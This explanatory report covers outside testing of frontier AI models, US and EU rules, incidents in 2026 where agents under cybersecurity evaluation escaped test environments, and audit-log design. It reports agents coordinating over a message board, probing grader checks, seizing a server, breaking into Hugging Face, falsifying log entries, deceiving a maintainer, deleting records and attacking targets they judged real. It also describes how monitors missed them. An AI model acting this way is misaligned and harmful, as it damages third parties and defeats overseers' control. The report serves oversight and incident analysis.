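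Security is the companies' strongest reason for limiting what they share with outside testers. Criminals and foreign intelligence services would want a version of Astra without safeguards, and each outside laboratory with a login is another place to steal it from. Some information is also dangerous by itself, so OpenAI keeps details that could help attackers out of its public report on safeguards and shows its biological attack scenarios only to selected outsiders.

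Companies also protect trade secrets. When OpenAI first hid its models' raw reasoning from customers in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Launch schedules also leave little time for testing, because the final version of a model exists only shortly before release, and test results from an early version may not apply to it.

Charnock and colleagues accept that wider access creates security risks and strains companies' staff, but think that technical measures and safeguards from other industries can probably deal with most of these problems. For example, a tester could work in a secure room at the company, under a contract that protects trade secrets but not embarrassing results. The scheduling argument against more outside testing is the least convincing in Astra's case, because OpenAI had already delayed the model for weeks for safety reasons, and one more week for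 Apollo and AISI would have added comparatively little.

### How US federal policy changed during 2026

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seemed likely to gain a bigger role. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements that let the government test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI later tested Fable 5's safeguards.

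On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (U.S. Senate, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), which called for a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. A week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. The export-control directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline followed three days later.

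CAISI also lost two leaders between April and July. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in an August letter to the Commerce Department that the administration had pushed out the AI researcher Collin Burns in April, four days into his job as head. His successor resigned in July after three months.

The White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. Officials went over it with industry the next day. They had no plan to publish it, and only companies in the process would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among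 those companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

There is a case for keeping parts of the testing framework secret. A company that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass, and a published list of hacking tests might help hackers. Neither reason applies to the general rules, such as how dangerous a model must be before the government reviews it. The Next Web argued that classified benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day government preview amount in practice to a gate on release that companies cannot publicly challenge. Smaller developers outside the group cannot prepare for it.

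Later in September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which drew on reporting by Politico. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with AISI's testing of Astra before its release that same month, unless a US agency had tested it first. OpenAI describes no US government testing in its account of outside evaluations.

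Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two models in a month that Anthropic had not submitted. AISI had no legal power to demand access, which had always depended on the companies' goodwill.

The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble in the US.

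On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. On 9 October, the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Accord's first deadlines followed in December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

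CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In the autumn, its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office as well, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised doubts about the centre's independence. A testing body will find it harder to persuade people that its results are purely technical when it answers to the same officials who promote the industry and who were in open conflict with one of the industry's largest companies in June.

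### What the law requires

State law in America mostly requires companies to describe their testing. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used none can comply by saying so. The law also protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

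New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter limit of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Because annual audits cover a company's past conduct, the auditor may not see a dangerous model until customers have been using it for months.

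Among these jurisdictions, only the EU has a law that directly requires red-teaming. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. Providers can do this themselves, but the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model, and can appoint independent experts and demand access.

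The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators in addition to their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they have searched and found nobody qualified. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, and Meta refused. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for appropriate access without defining it, and they offer their three levels partly to fill that gap. Until the term is defined, a provider can argue that three days of access is appropriate.

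| Rules | Who must test | Who may check | What the public sees | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework and Accord | Nobody by law | Federal agencies and hired auditors, by agreement | The framework is unpublished | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework | Outside evaluators, if the developer invites them | Framework and a report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
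| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The developer, under its own framework | A new state office | Safety framework | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | The developer | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | Safety framework | State penalties |
| EU AI Act and Code | The provider; Code signatories also use outsiders | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Summaries, where needed | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

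### The dispute over compulsory testing

People who favour voluntary testing can point out that the tests keep changing. OpenAI retired several of Astra's tests because models had become too capable for them or because the tests were flawed. Astra scored 100% on one public hacking benchmark, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it had memorised old software flaws during training. A law that named those tests would have been out of date before it took effect. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill that would have required yearly outside audits. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

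Legal requirements might also make companies less generous with evaluators. No law required OpenAI to give SecureBio a version without safeguards. Once a law lists what evaluators must get, a company's lawyers may advise it to provide nothing more. A government that can demand tests may also use them to stop releases for political reasons, a reasonable fear given that the June directive had no published standard behind it.

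The best argument for compulsory testing is that the company being tested now chooses its examiner, sets the time limit and can end the arrangement. A testing firm that depends on being hired again has a reason to soften its criticism. AISI is a public body that doesn't depend on such income, but it still lost access to a leading model in September and had no legal right to object. Voluntary rules have not kept the government out either. If The Next Web's description of the federal framework is right, companies already face something close to compulsory review, but without published criteria or a way to appeal.

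An American law requiring pre-release testing would probably have sent models to CAISSI before AISI. CAISSI kept losing directors in 2026 and was told not to publish. Compulsory testing by a body in that condition could be worse than voluntary testing by several independent ones.

The Astra case supports a legal minimum of time, access and freedom to publish for outside testers better than it supports a pass mark. More time would have let AISI finish its work on monitoring, and a right to publish would have let it release its findings whether or not OpenAI included them in the summary. A pass mark would have forced a regulator to decide whether 60 attacks in 499 simulated runs should stop a release, when AISI did not yet know whether the model would do the same outside a simulation.

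## What the logs showed in the July 2026 testing incidents

Models under cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic had already got into real companies' systems by the time AISI tested GPT-6 Astra against simulated targets. Both companies had records of this, but nobody at Anthropic read the relevant ones for months. OpenAI staff noticed warning signs three times before the break-in, but the tests continued.

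Most of these records are transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run of a model, including its instructions, its actions, their results and any reasoning it wrote. A network log records only which computers exchanged data, when, and how much.

### Six runs among 141,006

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own transcripts two days later for tests in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and four of those six runs involved the same organisation.

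All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden text on another machine. They used test environments built by Irregular, the firm that also measured Astra's hacking ability. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

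The first incident went undiscovered for about three months, although finding it took only about a day once someone looked. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. Reviewing a random 10% of the 141,006 runs would have missed all six incident runs about 53% of the time, and reviewing a random 1% would have missed them about 94% of the time.

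### What a network log leaves out

The test environments were supposed to be closed, so a single connection to an outside address in the network logs would have proved that they weren't. Checking those logs could have uncovered the fault sooner than reading any transcript. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could both have reviewed their network logs or transcripts more thoroughly.

But in each case a network log would have shown only a test machine exchanging data with a stranger's server, not how the model interpreted what it found. In all four runs against the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model treated its targets as part of the exercise until late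 in the run, when it concluded that one was real and stopped.

If nothing available to a model shows that its target is real, closing the network and correcting the model's instructions may be enough to fix the problem. A model that writes that the target is real and attacks anyway probably also needs different training.

### OpenAI's warnings from May to July

OpenAI's break-in came from a test called ExploitGym, which asks agents to exploit known flaws in software. The agents worked in separate environments without internet access but shared a server from which they could install software packages. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on that server. Some also used it to reach the internet. OpenAI published a timeline of the warnings in a technical report on 26 August.

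| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | They advised that the run did not have to stop |
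| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the package server. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs that day and linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July |

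The decision of 27 June is easier to criticise in hindsight. A security tool monitoring a hacking test will detect hacking, so the on-call staff may have thought the test was working as intended. But they had also found that agents meant to work alone were passing messages, which was not part of the test.

In July, staff handled the server competently, preserving its storage and reporting the flaw to the software's developer. But the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of the message board when they dealt with the outage. They lacked the most important fact about the problem, even though one team had seen the board in May and the on-call staff had identified it eight days before the outage.

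Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response and that it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

Even on 19 July, staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37 UTC, more than five hours after the 12:03 alert. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems.

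### How two companies' records fitted together

Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack on its own. It reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

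Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face first asked Claude Fable 5 and an older Opus model to help read its logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Fable's safeguards had mistaken a victim's evidence for an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

Hugging Face found from the logs that the attack involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

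### The UK institute's alert

AISI discovered its own incident much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to persuade an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm. It later simulated this kind of situation for Astra.

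The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the test itself, and AISI noticed the activity because an agent had used an anonymity network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an ordinary connection to an outside website would not have looked suspicious and might well have gone unnoticed for longer.

AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models. It says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

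### What METR and Redwood concluded from OpenAI's records

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days' work at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

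They concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set. OpenAI's own figures are consistent with this. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The researchers found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic grader worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they thought the grader would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. Hugging Face could count hostile actions in its own logs, but it would have needed the transcripts to learn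 any of this.

The choice of transcripts also affected the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it supplied 1,196 that mentioned the message board. The researchers say that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report.

The transcripts had gaps and lacked times for individual actions. In about 7% of cases, they contained entries that agents had falsified in small experiments. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs. Falsified entries are one reason to keep a tamper-evident log outside the reach of the system it records.

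Many transcripts were also too long for anyone to read in six days, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings, so the chronology in the table above is based on OpenAI's own account. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the limits surprising but noted that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back. METR took no payment. The researchers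 say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

Another LessWrong post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticizes OpenAI's technical report for including almost no reasoning in the models' own words and none from employees. The first criticism is a little unfair, since OpenAI quoted the models at length in the summary it published the same day. The second is a good point, because OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the run could continue on 27 June, and an account of that decision may be more useful to other companies than anything the agents wrote.

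### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic's July review missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to give METR, in a set that the original search had overlooked. Anthropic disclosed it in September. It was the earliest known incident, having happened in January, and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

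The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It automatically filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that matched, just under 2%. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Further review of the transcripts also changed Anthropic's account of the damage. In July, the company reported that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, it added that the model had deleted records.

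### How far it was an operational failure

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour fits its makers' intentions. Someone had left the network open, the instructions said it was closed, and Claude "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

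OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed break-ins during tests with Irregular, and The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) treated the firm as a single point of failure, arguing that the story was "never about the models". Irregular said that none of the incidents was a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

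But the Hugging Face attack did not involve Irregular, as EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) points out, and neither did a similar case with the Chinese model Kimi. AISI's case is even harder to blame on a contractor, because AISI ran the test itself and intentionally left internet access on. Mythos 5 still took 17 unsanctioned actions. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

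By September, Anthropic had written that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had edited the evidence shown to the model at points in the transcripts and rerun the model from those points.

The operational explanation fits Opus 4.7 fairly well. The model went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clear limits in the task might have prevented some of the harm. With Mythos 5, however, making it clearer that the internet was real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

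The research model's decision to stop was also weak evidence, because the model backed off only about 5.5% of the time when the researchers reran it from that point. A transcript records one run, and the same model could easily have done something else.

Anthropic also found that one of its own decisions probably contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now says that leaving out that training was a mistake.

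In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and when the models did harm, they correctly wrote that something about the setting was fake. The rates may therefore overstate the danger in real use. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative, because they all faced the same scenario.

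The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still attributed the incidents to a problem in the supply chain of evaluations rather than to four separate model failures. This explains how the models reached the internet, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. But it doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did once it was online. Anthropic's July description therefore made that model's behavior sound better than it was, though it was more accurate for Opus 4.7.

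### Watching live and reviewing later

A later review can identify who was affected, but only after the harm is done. Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to step in. It would sometimes have had to act quickly, as when Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

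Anthropic tested whether two of its existing monitors would have caught the three incidents in its July report. One, the auto-mode check in its programming tool Claude Code, examines each action before it happens. The other, a language model, reads transcripts afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before each action | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
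| Later review, with the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably a miss | Flagged about 50% | Caught |
| Later review, without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | Not reported | Probably a miss |

Mythos 5's written reasoning led the reviewing model to conclude that everything was simulated, so hiding the reasoning made the review far better. But the research model's reasoning revealed the incident, because the model had written that it had harmed something real. To catch both kinds of case, a company could run the review twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

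Anthropic's classifiers against hacking would have blocked all three incidents almost immediately, but they would also block the legitimate test. A monitor for hacking tests has to detect when an agent leaves the exercise, so it must be given the limits of the exercise.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors while investigating this incident. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so a better alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

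### What the testers changed

OpenAI's new rule addresses that weakness by giving responders 30 minutes after the most severe alerts to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

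Anthropic built a live monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The company reports that the monitor reliably catches behaviour like that in the incidents, though it built the monitor in response to them. AISI is also introducing live monitoring.

Before every evaluation, Anthropic now wants testers to verify that the environment is closed and to have the model try to break out, under close supervision and without internet access. This attempt red-teams the test environment instead of the product. AISI now requires anyone who wants internet access for a test to justify it. Both organisations want testers to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents facing impossible tasks were the most likely to look elsewhere for a solution.

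Anthropic advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as part of the exercise. AISI's results support this advice, since Astra's attacks became rare once the rules explicitly banned internet use. Testers still need a closed network, because the OpenAI agents knew the rules of their exercise and looked for ways around them.

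Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It has since asked every organisation that runs such tests with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices, and it promised to check its contractors more rigorously. A commitment is weaker than an audit of the contractor's network settings and logs. Anthropic worked with Irregular for months while each misunderstood how the other had set up the tests.

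Customers of the same contractor also need to hear about each other's incidents quickly. CyberScoop dates OpenAI's incident with Irregular to 29 July, two days after Anthropic told Irregular about Anthropic's own incident. If the test ran on that date, Irregular already knew that its environments could reach the internet when OpenAI's model got out the same way.

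## What EU law and standards require an audit log to record

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI decided for themselves what to record in the tests that went wrong in July 2026. The EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The main provision, Article 12, is under 200 words and leaves most of the detail to technical standards that are still unfinished.

### Article 12, clause by clause

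The first paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The software firm therefore has to design its hiring chatbot so that it can log events automatically, and a manager's handwritten notes would not be enough.

The second paragraph requires enough traceability to suit the system's intended purpose. The log must be able to capture events relevant to:

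- identifying a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose
- the provider's post-market monitoring
- monitoring by the deployer while the system is running.

If the chatbot suddenly recommended far fewer women, that would point to a risk. A switch to a new underlying model might be a substantial modification. The retailer also needs records for its own use, such as finding shops where managers reject people without opening their conversations.

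The third paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a station camera with a watchlist. Here the Act lists a minimum record. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. (Another article normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.)

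Even this list covers only matches, not the faces that the system compared without finding a match. An auditor with only the minimum record could count the wrong matches, but could not work out what share of passers-by the system had wrongly flagged or whether it had missed someone on the watchlist. The list also omits the model version and the score threshold for a match. The broader duties in the second paragraph may fill some of these gaps.

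For hiring, Article 12 has no list at all. It doesn't mention conversations, model versions or protection against tampering.

### Six months of logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, sets a different period.

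Each party's duty covers only the logs under its control. If the software firm hosts the chatbot's log and the retailer can only view it, most of the duty falls on the firm. The laboratory that developed the model probably has records of the same conversations, but these articles do not bind it because it provides the model, not the high-risk system.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August, so a company that deleted its transcripts after six months would have had no record of it. The Act did not require Anthropic to keep those transcripts, but the same problem could arise if a rejected applicant complained in the seventh month. Because the storage period must suit the purpose, a regulator has grounds to expect longer storage in such cases, although the privacy of the people in the log is a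 reason to keep the period short.

### Why the start dates moved

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and remote biometric identification. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and lifts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

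The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records. That was six days before the first deadline. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeping the date was not justified because costs had risen as a result of late standards and guidance and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

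The Commission had wanted to tie the rules' start date to the readiness of the standards. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but they may again have to prepare without finished standards.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The software firm could therefore launch its chatbot in November 2027 and keep selling the same design without the required log. This exemption should last longer for a lift than for a chatbot, since replacing the chatbot's underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

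### How the draft standards define an event

Article 12 does not define "event", so an engineer could take the word to mean a crash, a single answer or every keystroke. Two draft standards are meant to settle this. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard written for the Act.

According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, contains the technical foundations, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, fits them to the Act and includes the mapping that can create a presumption of conformity. A provider would need both, because the May 2026 draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents that form part of its requirements.

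The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN circulated for comment, describes a log entry as having parts such as a time, source, event type, content and severity level. It sorts the triggers for an entry into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. In the hiring chatbot, a CV with hidden instructions would fall under operation, an automatic alert that recommendations had become biased under monitoring, and a manager overruling a recommendation under human oversight.

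The draft does not require providers to log all of these. They must consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which to log. They must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, along with any limits due to storage or privacy. They must also specify what happens when logging fails, for instance because the log's memory is full. This is useful because a system that stops recording without warning can look the same as one in which nothing is happening.

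The draft is more specific about the content of error entries. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the error's code, message and severity, any attempts to retry or recover, and whether the system notified the user.

The European draft groups events by the purposes in Article 12, from identifying hazardous situations to monitoring by deployers. It has a separate clause for each item in the biometric list. It also requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log.

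Neither standard was finished by the end of September 2026. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an ISO record showing that ISO/IEC 24970 had been in its final approval stage since 28 August. prEN 18229-1 was listed as under approval on 29 September. The European catalogue gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. That would leave providers of hiring systems less than six months to adapt to the final text.

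### A log for the hiring chatbot

Suppose an applicant finishes talking to the chatbot on 3 March 2028. A useful log might contain the following fields.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2028-03-03, 14:07:22 UTC | Putting events in order |
| Conversation | C-5582 | Linking all entries about this applicant |
| Model version | Release of 12 January 2028 | Checking whether a new model changed the results |
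| Instructions version | System prompt 31 | Checking whether a rule such as "prefer a steady work history" was in force |
| Input reference | Location and hash of the stored chat and CV | Finding the text without copying personal data into the log |
| Output | Score 48 of 100, "do not interview" | Establishing what the manager saw |
| Tool call | Read job description 112; succeeded | Establishing what else influenced the score |
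| Human decision | Manager M-207 opened the chat at 16:30 and rejected the applicant at 16:31 | Checking whether a person really reviewed the case |

The manager acts more than two hours after the chatbot does. The manager's decision belongs in a new entry with the same conversation number, because software that can complete an old entry can also alter it.

The input reference includes a hash, a short code that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of data. If the stored CV still gives the same hash, it is the one the model read. When the firm has to delete the CV, it can keep the log entry. The firm should add a random value to the data before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could recover guessable data, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible value until one matched.

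Storing these records is fairly cheap. Suppose the firm sells the chatbot to many retailers and handles a million calls a day, each taking up 20 kilobytes including the stored text. The log would grow by 20 gigabytes a day and reach about 3.7 terabytes after 183 days, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Deciding what to record, protecting it and having someone read it cost more.

### A hash chain over three records

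A firm under investigation might edit its log. A hash chain can make such edits detectable, because each record includes a hash of the previous one, and an edited record no longer matches the hash in the next record.

A toy version, simple enough to check on a calculator, computes a record's hash by adding its score to the previous record's hash, squaring the sum and keeping the last three digits.

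| Record | Score | Previous hash | Calculation | This record's hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 000 | 71² = 5,041 | 041 |
| 2 | 58 | 041 | 99² = 9,801 | 801 |
| 3 | 64 | 801 | 865² = 748,225 | 225 |

If someone then changes the first applicant's score from 71 to 40 to justify a rejection, the first record's hash becomes 600. The second record still contains the original hash, 041, so the change is obvious.

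A careful forger would recalculate the rest of the chain, changing the second hash to 964 and the third to 784, so that all three records agree again. The only remaining sign is the final hash, which is now 784 instead of 225. If the firm sent the number 225 to the retailer on the day, the retailer can prove that somebody rewrote the log, which nobody could do if the firm kept the only copy.

The toy rule is easy to cheat because there are at most 1,000 possible hashes, so a forger could soon find another score that gives the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

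*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents built on this principle. In the paper's tests, the recorder detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It typically added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At a million events a day, that is about 48 seconds of processing and half a gigabyte of storage daily.

Their recorder can also publish its latest hash on a public blockchain, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone neutral to hold the hashes. The software firm and the retailer already have a contract, so they could name a neutral recipient in it and send that person the latest hash every night.

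### Why a valid chain can still mislead

If the chatbot had rejected another applicant between records 2 and 3 without writing an entry, the calculations in the table would be exactly the same, and the chain would still end in 225. A hash chain protects the integrity of a log, meaning that nobody has changed what is in it, but it doesn't show whether the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

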